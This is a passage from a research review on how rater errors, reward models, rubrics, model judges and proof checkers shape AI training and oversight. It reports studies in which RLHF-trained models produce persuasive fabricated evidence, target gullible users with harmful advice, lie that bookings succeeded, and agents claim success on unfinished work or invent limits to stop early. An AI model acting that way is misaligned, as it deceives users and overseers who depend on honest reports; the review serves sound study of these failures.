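Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with one that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python". A model can start with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but to get "python" into their answers, the models learned to write something that looked like computer code and then made up its output.

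The number of mistakes at the start of training did not predict the damage. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept answers close to the correct one, whether too high or too low. When they had it accept near misses in only one direction, the checker initially made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up less accurate. The researchers suggest that this pushed the models toward consistent over- or underestimates.

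Gupta and Joshi find the same distinction across the studies they review. For random errors, learning speed depends on one minus the sum of the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, which is 1 − 2e if both rates are e. In one study, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when no rewards were flipped. But when the judge was a language model easily fooled by phrases typical of careful reasoning, 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

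Random noise can do harm. Another model's performance collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, and when training is limited, a delay can become a permanent loss. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used Qwen models and most used mathematics. A single word won't trigger mistakes in human raters as reliably as it does in a faulty checker. But the experiments suggest that developers should ask both how often raters make mistakes and whether a policy can learn to trigger those mistakes.

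### When the outputs get close to the target

Training also changes the outputs that raters have to compare. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* by training a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips of the robot. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies on the choices of an artificial rater that always preferred whichever clip scored higher on a hand-written formula.

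In the first round, when the robot's movements were mostly random, policies trained on people's labels did better than those trained on the artificial rater's. The researchers think it helped that people often called a pair a tie, which the artificial rater never did. The two kinds of policy then performed similarly until the tenth and last round of labels, after which the policies trained on people's labels fell behind. For standing, they earned 61% of the score of a policy trained directly on the formula, compared with 96% for those trained on the artificial rater's labels. The gaps were smaller for walking (80% against 91%) and running (53% against 60%).

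Agreement among the people rose over the same period, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people found it harder to guide the robot as it approached the target behavior, but they also suggest that the rising agreement means the comparisons had become easier. Both could be true if people increasingly agreed on a feature that the formula didn't reward. The robot that people had trained to walk was running, since both its feet left the ground. The formula isn't a perfect definition of walking either. The policies also kept training long after the last labels, so part of the gap may come from movements that nobody had judged.

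The researchers also tested whether a developer could improve the policy by keeping only labels with high agreement. After the first round, they trained policies on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, and 100 random pairs:

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
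| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

A score of 1 means a policy did as well as one trained on the formula itself. Low-agreement labels were the worst choice every time, so agreement carried some information. But random pairs beat high-agreement pairs on two tasks, and the difference on the third was within the variation between runs. Selecting for agreement may discard close comparisons that the reward model needs. The researchers ran this test only at the start of training, so it doesn't show whether filtering would have helped later, when the policies fell behind.

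### Do language models learn to mislead raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a language model's wrong answers more convincing. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem (34 on average).

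The researchers trained the models on three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another from votes on Chatbot Arena. There weren't enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the third reward was based on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. Passing the two easiest tests also correlated more strongly with the raters' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

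Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering judged the reading task, with three minutes per answer and access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them:

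| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so changes in which questions they could answer don't distort it. The figure in that column rose by about 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programming. With the first reward, raters did worse than chance.

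Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they hadn't become careless. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or included irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent and contained more convincing fabricated quotations and statistics. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which many faulty programs passed. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the pre-RLHF model's program passed 58% but failed the first test a rater wrote.

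As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy improved, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it against the story.

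The policy usually couldn't find the answer either. The code cut the stories to fit a 482-token limit, and in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model without that information can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

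They then ran a corrected version with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it write out its reasoning before answering. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

To separate the effects of these changes, they kept the new model but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the story to improve. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but now it did not. In their summary, they attribute that fall entirely to the missing information, but this result means the change of model or the other adjustments must have mattered too.

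Chandna and colleagues report that the original authors defended the missing information as a deliberate design choice, because people who evaluate AI outputs also have limited information. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper doesn't mention that the reward models lacked the story or that the code had shortened it. The defense also doesn't match the experiment's raters, who had three minutes with the story while the reward models had none of it.

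The re-examination corrected only one of the three settings and included no human raters. A model that is right 72% of the time might still be more convincing than before when it is wrong, and only human judgments could settle that. On the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code had shortened roughly a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They didn't rerun that experiment with corrections.

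The original raters' verdicts still stand. Training produced models whose wrong outputs fooled more people, even though no one instructed the models to deceive. But the study no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or an effect of this size. Its reading experiment is better understood as an extreme case of a hard output, in which the judge that supplied the reward gave correctness no weight because it couldn't assess it. The programming result is less affected, because the flawed reward there was designed to imitate how raters really test programs.

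Other experiments found similar effects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). In *RLHS* (2025), a model trained on immediate ratings scored higher on immediate satisfaction than one trained on ratings made after the consequences were simulated, but its advice was less useful to people.

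### When the model can tell who is rating

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. In an earlier study of that risk, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a safety-tuned Llama model on the conversations that simulated users had liked most and least.

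Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. A simulated chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take heroin before a food critic's visit, and the model called a small hit a great idea. When a booking system failed, the model told users their booking had succeeded. The users couldn't see the error message, so they rated the lie highly.

The researchers then made only 2% of users easy to sway. Suppose such users give a harmful reply +1 and everyone else gives it −1. A model that treats all users alike would average −0.96 on harmful replies and learn to avoid them. But the researchers' model also received notes about each user's character, and it learned to give harmful replies only to users who would reward them. When a man described losing his temper with his staff and wife, the model encouraged him to explore the causes if the notes described him as independent. If they described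 him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

An error that only 2% of raters make would look like negligible noise in a dataset that doesn't identify raters. But once the model can predict which raters will make the error, it can exploit it as easily as an error that every rater makes.

Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data improved scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce harmful advice, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. A developer relying on those tests could therefore wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

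These users were language models, and the researchers' instructions made some of them easy to sway. The notes about users were also unusually explicit, although follow-up experiments with more susceptible users suggested that subtler cues could be enough. The study shows that a model can learn through training to identify and target a vulnerable minority, but not how often this happens with real users. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge it. But a model can still learn to exploit mistakes that most raters make.

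### Appearing to succeed

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described a related pattern in everyday work with AI agents. On large tasks that a program can't easily check, the agents often left parts unfinished, reported success and played down problems. The researcher called this "apparent-success-seeking". The account is based mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

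In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, it described the old code as a feature that kept the program compatible with earlier versions. When the researcher asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. In another case, a setup script printed error messages, but the model reported that the job was done.

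Redwood Research suspects the cause is how developers grade difficult tasks during training. If a grader notices a visible failure but not a missing part, a model scores higher by skipping the part than by attempting it and failing. It also scores higher by not mentioning the omission. This is another case of the effort-budget problem, where the report is the surface and the finished work is the quality.

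The explanation is plausible, but the account can't establish it because it relies largely on one person's experience with unusually long and difficult tasks. The researcher also acknowledges that some failures may reflect a lack of ability. A reply, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, argues that the behavior looks more like a reflex than a pursuit of reward, because it continues even when the user plainly dislikes it. Redwood Research partly agrees, attributing most of it to a mix of habits that worked in training rather than to a single goal or deliberate sabotage. But some of the behavior did adapt. When the researcher required the model to complete a checklist before stopping, it made up time limits to justify stopping anyway.

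According to the account, there is a 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like these, but similar behavior is likely to persist where human experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. A developer could test the suspected cause by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, grading one on its report and the other on a full inspection of its work, and comparing how often each conceals a failure.

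## Better labels and substitutes for them

Errors that raters share do more damage in training than random ones, so a remedy that only makes labels more consistent can leave the most harmful errors in place. Developers can change who the raters are, what they are given to work with, what they look for and how they answer. They can also replace the raters with a language model or a mechanical check.

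### Choosing raters by their results

The most direct remedy is to test raters on items with known answers, keep those who do well and give their votes more weight. If raters' errors are independent, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets zero. The 90% rater therefore outvotes five 60% raters, but not six. The Dawid-Skene method estimates raters' accuracy from their votes alone, so it can produce high estimates for raters who follow the same misleading cue. Testing raters on questions with known answers prevents this, provided the test contains the cue. For example, if many of the wrong answers in the test are more polished than the correct ones, a rater who judges by polish will score badly even if all her colleagues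 judge the same way.

Items with known answers tend to be easy, which weakens this remedy. Answers are easiest to establish when they are short or a program can check them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contrasts short-answer and competition mathematics with ten research-level problems whose proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A developer who needs a thousand test items will mostly end up with the short-answer kind. The developer will probably also drop any item on which specialists disagree, so the test loses the equivalent of the borderline biopsies.

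Screening raters with easy items can select the wrong people. Suppose one rater gets 95% of easy items right but only 35% of hard ones, because she judges by polish when she can't check the answer. Another gets 88% of easy items and 60% of hard ones right. The first rater scores higher on the test, but if half of the real work is hard, she will be right 65% of the time and the second rater will be right 74% of the time.

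Some hard items have known answers, often because someone found a mistake late. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a recent case. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The original versions would test a rater far better than a textbook exercise, if she hadn't heard about the error. The developer would have to mix them with manuscripts that specialists had found to be correct, and hard items with known answers will always be scarce.

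### More time, tools and context

More time helps raters who have the expertise to check the output. A mathematician given a day instead of twenty minutes would probably find the division by zero in proof B, but someone who can't follow the argument would not find it even with a month. More time also doesn't resolve disagreements about what raters should value. GDPval's raters spent over an hour on each comparison and still agreed only 71% of the time.

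Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared three ways of working while building a dataset for training reward models. In the first, raters saw only the conversation and two answers. In the second, they also had notes written by language models, which described the type of task, the qualities a user would want and how to judge that particular item. In the third, they followed a protocol that let them use search engines and language models. It required them to search when checking facts and to have a model run any code, but they remained responsible for the verdict. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set of labels:

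| What the raters had | Reward model's average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 |
| Notes on each item | 72.1 |
| Full protocol with tools | 74.2 |

The same raters labeled a different subset of the data each time. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be chance. The advantage of the notes over no notes is barely larger than 0.6 points, but the gain from the full protocol is too large for differences between the subsets to explain. The scores measure the reward models rather than the raters' accuracy, though several of the benchmarks use questions with verified answers. The raters spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, so the experiment provides little evidence about twelve-page proofs.

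Tools can remove some errors that raters share. If every rater believes the same medical myth, a search may correct them all. But if they all consult the same language model, they may all copy its mistakes.

Context removes a different kind of disagreement. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about twice as often when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous. Telling them the user's age and medical history might settle many of those cases, but the developer has to account for what the model knew. A rater who learns that the user has kidney disease may mark down an answer for ignoring it, even though the user never mentioned it. She should instead judge whether the model ought to have asked.

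### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of criteria that a rater marks as met or not met. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) has 566 such criteria, called checks, for 100 simulated workdays in which an AI agent does an office job among simulated colleagues. In one task, the agent is a television programming director. A network broadcast displaces a local show, and the agent must not offer the show's advertiser another slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing.

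Each check starts with a one-sentence requirement, followed by the exact facts it depends on, why the behavior matters, how to decide whether the requirement was met, and what to accept and reject. It also cites where the agent could have learned what was expected, in this case the advertiser's contract. Before using a task, the researchers tested its rubric. A workday done correctly had to pass every check, and about seven deliberately flawed versions had to fail the checks written for them. In these tests, 92.8% of the checks caught at least one flawed version, but the remaining checks were not shown to detect a failure.

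The scoring rule matters as much as the criteria. On one CoworkerBench workday, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 passed 11 of the 12 checks for this task but offered the advertiser a slot without approval. Averaging the checks would give it 92%, but CoworkerBench fails any workday with a failed check. That rule makes sense when a mistake is hard to undo, but it also lets one badly written check fail good work. A developer who uses weighted points instead has to decide how much an unauthorized promise should count against correct emails.

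Barres and colleagues also removed the rubric. They gave five language models records of workdays and asked only whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to just 22% to 38% of the workdays that had failed under the rubric. The researchers then looked at workdays these models had approved and examined the failed checks that every quality reviewer had considered fair. In 47% of cases, the model's explanation never mentioned the failure. In 39%, the model described the prohibited act and approved of it, and in the other 14% it named the problem but approved the workday anyway. When the agent offered the advertiser a slot too early, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reasoned that "the slot is hers to schedule".

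The rubric therefore directed judges to facts they might overlook, which reduces careless errors, but it also replaced their idea of good work with the researchers' idea. That moves the judgment into the choice of criteria. For example, somebody had to decide that a programming director may not offer airtime on her own authority. Reviewers judged the checks fair in 501 of 562 ratings. Professionals who did the workdays themselves explained 286 of the checks they had missed, and said that in their own jobs they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 of them. The other 82 may set a higher standard than those professionals consider normal, as the 30 criteria in *ClinConsensus* apparently did for the physicians whose own answers met only ten.

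For the two proofs, a rubric could include the criterion "every division is by a quantity that the proof has shown to be nonzero". A rater with modest training could use it to find the flaw in proof B. But the people who write the rubric have to anticipate that kind of mistake. If they share a blind spot, every rater who applies the rubric faithfully will share it too.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

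Many developers collect comparisons because they assume that people can compare two answers more reliably than they can score one. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this assumption with 33 students on a graduate computer science course. The students rated 1,440 answers from 1 to 5, one at a time. At another time, they chose between the same answers in 720 pairs, or stated no preference. Two students judged each item. To compare the two formats, the researchers converted each student's ratings of the two answers in a pair into a preference.

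Two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs when they compared the answers directly and on 54% when they rated them separately. Kappa was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for ratings. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, agreement was higher for ratings (86%) than for comparisons (81%). The study found no evidence that comparisons produce more reliable labels than ratings.

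Asking a rater to compare two answers cancels out her harshness, and so does subtracting her rating of one answer from her rating of the other. Subtraction loses this advantage if the two ratings come from different people.

However, the two formats often produced different labels. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, barely more often than two students matched each other. Most items that caused strong disagreement in one format didn't in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. But occasion noise, where the same person answers differently at different times, could explain much of this, and the study can't rule it out because no student repeated the same format. With only two raters per item, one careless click can also make an easy item look ambiguous. In addition,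 the instructions were deliberately vague about what "quality" meant.

The study measured agreement and had no known answers to check against, so it can't show which format is more accurate. If the students all liked long answers, they would have favored them in both formats, whether or not those answers were better. Single ratings do show whether the better of two answers is any good, which a comparison doesn't. If a rater gives both answers a 1, the developer learns that both are bad, but "A is better" would have hidden that.

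### Letting raters say they cannot tell

The students chose "no preference" in 20% of their comparisons. An interface that forced a choice would have recorded these as wins and losses. But "no preference" can mean either that the answers are equally good or that the rater can't tell which is better, so developers should offer these as separate options. If raters who can't check a valid proof and an invalid one call them a tie, the reward model learns to score them equally. Developers should leave "cannot tell" labels out of the reward model's training, and can send those items to someone better equipped to judge them.

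In CoworkerBench, the language model that acts as judge can mark a check as undecidable, and the workday then gets no score. Liu and colleagues discarded pairs of answers when a rater could not determine which was better.

Suppose a rater can check 40% of her items and is right on 95% of those. On the rest, she picks the more polished output and is right 40% of the time. If she has to choose every time, 62% of her labels will be correct. If she can say "cannot tell" and does so whenever she can't check, 95% of her remaining labels will be correct, but none will cover the hard items. The reward model will still have to score hard outputs using what it learned from easy ones. A "cannot tell" option also helps only if raters notice when they can't judge an item. Most of the pathologists' mismatches with the expert panel came from readings they felt confident about.

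When several people judge the same item, the developer can keep a record of how much they disagree. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models, each on a different set of 2,000 comparisons of summaries. One set had the highest agreement among raters, one had the lowest, one covered the full range of agreement, and one was random. The model trained on the full range best predicted people's choices on new pairs, and the model trained on low-agreement pairs did worst.

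Predicting people's choices differed from recognizing good summaries. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of other summaries. The full-range model's scores correlated better with ratings of relevance than the high-agreement model's did (rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.51), but much worse with ratings of factual consistency with the source text (0.35 and 0.75). Some of this may be chance, because there was only one model per dataset. Still, filtering by agreement may change which qualities the reward model learns as well as remove noise.

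If the raters disagree about values, keeping the spread at least prevents the majority's view from looking unanimous, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

### Model judges

Language models are fast and cheap, and they don't get tired. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human raters:

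1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researchers set one person aside and check, item by item, whether her label or the model's is closer to the labels of the remaining people.
3. They repeat this for each person, using a statistical test that makes some allowance for the model's lower cost.
4. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people.

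On nine of the ten datasets in the study, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The study used six models and four prompting methods, so each dataset offered many chances for a pass.

Calderon and colleagues object to ordinary agreement measures because these can show at most that a model matches people, not that it is a better alternative. Their own test lets a model beat a person, but only by agreeing more closely with the other people. Suppose the people all favor polished answers, like the earlier pair of raters, who agreed on 82% of items but were usually wrong. A judge that was always right would agree with each of them on just 34% of items and fail the test. A judge that always picked the polished answer would agree with each of them on 90% and pass, despite being wrong on 70%.

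If human labels are the only standard, a model judge counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with them, even when it is right. To show that a model judges better than people, researchers need to score both against answers from another source, such as a confirmed diagnosis or an error the researchers planted themselves.

CoworkerBench comes close to showing that a model judge is more accurate than its reviewers. On individual checks, a reviewer who couldn't see the judge's rulings agreed with them 93.1% of the time and with a second reviewer 90.4% of the time. Chance would have produced about 75% agreement in both cases, so the kappas were 0.71 and 0.61. If the errors were all independent, the judge would have to be more accurate than the reviewers, by the reasoning used to identify the best of three raters. After the reviewers discussed their disagreements, the judge matched their consensus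 on 97.8% of rulings, which suggests that many of the earlier mismatches were oversights by a reviewer.

But the judge's overall verdict differed from the reviewers' consensus on eight of 150 workdays, and each time the judge passed a workday that the reviewers failed. Barres and colleagues warn that their published pass rates may therefore be too high, and that the judge may make the same mistakes as the agents it grades. The reviewers and the judge also applied the same rubric, so their agreement shows that the judge can apply the researchers' criteria but doesn't show that the criteria are right.

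Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim. For mathematics and programming, they consider language models "more efficient and reliable than human annotators", because few raters are experts in every kind of problem. They especially favor models with advanced reasoning abilities. Their figures support a more limited conclusion. They relabeled pairs that people had already verified and measured how often each method reproduced the original labels:

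| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

Models alone did worse than people alone, even on objective questions. The people who made the original labels had used language models and other tools, which favors methods that also use them. In a separate experiment, filtering the training data with models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3. The researchers used models from 2024 and 2025, though. Models have since proved research-level theorems, so most raters probably no longer have an advantage over them in mathematics.

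### Tests and measured outcomes

A mechanical check, such as running a program and comparing the result with the expected one, doesn't depend on how the model's output looks. But people still choose the tests, and a policy can learn to pass only those. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests, it wrote faulty programs that fooled more raters.

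Measured outcomes can correct a mistake that a whole profession shares, which no panel of its members could do. If every physician misjudges a drug, whether patients recover can still reveal the error. But outcomes are slow and partly random. If one model's research plans succeed 60% of the time and another's 40%, a single success is weak evidence of which model wrote the plan, let alone whether the plan was sound. If laboratories carried out 100 plans from each, however, the better model would come out ahead more than 99% of the time. Outcomes are therefore more useful for comparing models than for labeling individual outputs. People must also still decide what to measure, such as whether a patient survived, felt better or came back.

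### Formal proof

The strictest mechanical check is formal proof, in which a model writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean and a program verifies every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, examines what this established for OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. About 45% of them came with Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did. Lean would have rejected a formal proof that relied on the sign error, no matter how many readers had missed it.

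A proof checker settles whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it could pass. A misstatement that made the theorem trivially true would be more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no such n would exist, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

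The formal statement may also be about something other than the paper's main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state that result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, so the mistake would be the reader's if they took "checked in Lean" to mean that it did.

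An expert can easily read a two-line statement, but some statements are themselves hard outputs. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library written by AI. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. This is reasonable evidence because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false, but it could also make the theorem easier to prove. Still, checking 5,600 lines of definitions is much less work than checking the proof.

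A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system can change an argument while translating it into Lean. If it translated proof B, it might add a separate case for when the denominator is zero without saying so. Lean would then accept the result, and the theorem would be true, but the proof the rater saw would still be invalid. Bastounis and colleagues argue that this kind of mismatch occurs in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Their objection matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or label it correctly, but it doesn't cast doubt on a theorem whose formal statement is right.

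Checkers can have bugs too. After AI agents helped expose flaws in Lean's own checker in August 2026, Lean's developers added four more checkers, as its creator explains in de Moura (2026), *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it is consistent, provided standard set theory is. Its developer then produced a version in another programming language, Rust, because a bug in the software that runs one version is unlikely to affect the other. Raters on a panel need to make independent errors for the same reason, but programmers can deliberately build independence into checkers.

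When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians rechecked it with con-leche, which Breitner created. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls worries that AI agents might exploit a bug in a checker instead of finding a proof. Breitner had not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

### Matching the remedy to the error

Most of the entries below follow from how each remedy works. No experiment has compared them all on the same outputs.

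| Remedy | Random error | Shared error | Missing information | Conflicting values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting raters by known answers | Reduces it | Reduces it if the test contains the misleading cue | Leaves it | Leaves them |
| More time and tools | Reduces it | Reduces it if raters can then check the content, but a common tool can add new errors | Supplies facts that raters can look up | Leaves them |
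| More context | Little effect | Little effect | Removes it if the right details are available | Leaves them |
| Rubric | Reduces oversights | Removes errors its authors anticipated and adds the authors' own | Helps only if it says what to assume | Lets the authors decide |
| Ratings instead of comparisons | No clear effect | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves them |
| "Cannot tell" and the full spread of answers | Removes some guesses | Helps only if raters know they can't check | Flags it | Records them without settling them |
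| Model judge | Reduces it | May copy people's errors or add its own | Leaves it unless the model can search | Applies whatever standard it was given or learned |
| Software tests | Nearly removes it | Removes the influence of appearance, but not gaps in the tests | Leaves it | Leaves them |
| Measured outcomes | Adds chance variation, which many cases average out | Can correct it, if the measure is right | Can reveal facts nobody had | Leaves people to choose what counts as success |
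| Formal proof | Nearly removes it for validity | Nearly removes it for validity, but not for a misstated theorem | Exposes unstated assumptions | Leaves them |

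## Supervising work that unaided raters cannot judge

Developers can run tests on a program and have a checker verify a formal proof, but they have no such check for a research strategy or an argument that a new AI system is safe, so a person has to judge these. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on work that unaided people can't judge reliably. Most of these methods give the rater an easier question instead of trying to make her more expert, and an AI system usually does the rest of the work.

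### Four easier questions

Decomposition splits a task into pieces small enough to judge. To assess a summary of a novel, a rater can compare summaries of short passages with the passages, then check whether those summaries support the overall one, without reading the whole book. This assumes that she judges each piece accurately and that correct pieces make a correct whole.

Checking one step of a piece of work can expose a flaw that is hard to see in the finished product. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals an AI agent and 30 minutes to predict which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, and participants were told this in the instructions. Without guidance, the agent constructed a label from some of the variables and then predicted it from the same variables, which produced a meaningless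 accuracy of about 90%. Eleven of the 20 submitted notebooks contained this error. A rater can find it by checking where the label came from, even though the result looks impressive in the notebook as a whole. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work, while experts more often broke the task into parts. With only 20 participants, these findings are suggestive at best.

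In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the rater picks the winner. Suppose one model defends the invalid proof B, and its opponent replies that the denominator on page nine can be zero. The rater can then check one line instead of reading twelve pages. Debate assumes that the rater can judge the disputed point and that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

Critique needs only one model, which points out possible faults for the rater to check. The rater must be able to tell real faults from invented ones. The critic must also find the faults that matter, because the rater may assume the work is sound if the critic doesn't point out any.

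In easy-to-hard training, people label only the cases they can judge, and developers hope that what the model learns carries over to harder ones. The labels must be accurate, but even perfect labels may not be enough, because the model could learn either to give correct answers or to give answers that raters would accept. Both rules produce the same answers on easy cases, so developers can't tell from the labels which one the model has learned.

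### Tests with withheld answers

To test whether these methods work, researchers use tasks whose answers they know but hide from the raters. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the usual design, called sandwiching, in which a non-expert uses the method under test to supervise a model, and an expert who took no part in the supervision evaluates the result. Records of the correct answers can replace the expert.

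Suppose non-experts are right 60% of the time on their own and 75% with help, while experts are right 90% of the time. The help has closed half the gap between non-experts and experts. If the model is right 80% of the time, the non-experts would have done better by copying it, but copying is useless as supervision because it never catches the model's mistakes. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy separately for the items the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

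These tests can't show that a method works on tasks beyond all experts, because somebody has to know the answers. A method that helps a student judge what a professor could judge alone may not help the professor judge something nobody understands. Some experiments imitate expertise by hiding a text from the rater and letting the models quote from it. These experiments can show that a method helps raters find missing facts, but not that it helps them follow reasoning they otherwise couldn't.

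Researchers can test a method on progressively harder tasks and see whether its benefit shrinks, but they still have to extrapolate beyond the last task with a known answer. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a proof checker can verify a result that no expert had been able to prove. Researchers could withhold the checker's verdict and test whether mathematicians with help can judge the informal argument. Success there would be little evidence that people with help can judge research strategies, which can't be checked against formal rules.

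### Catching the model's mistakes

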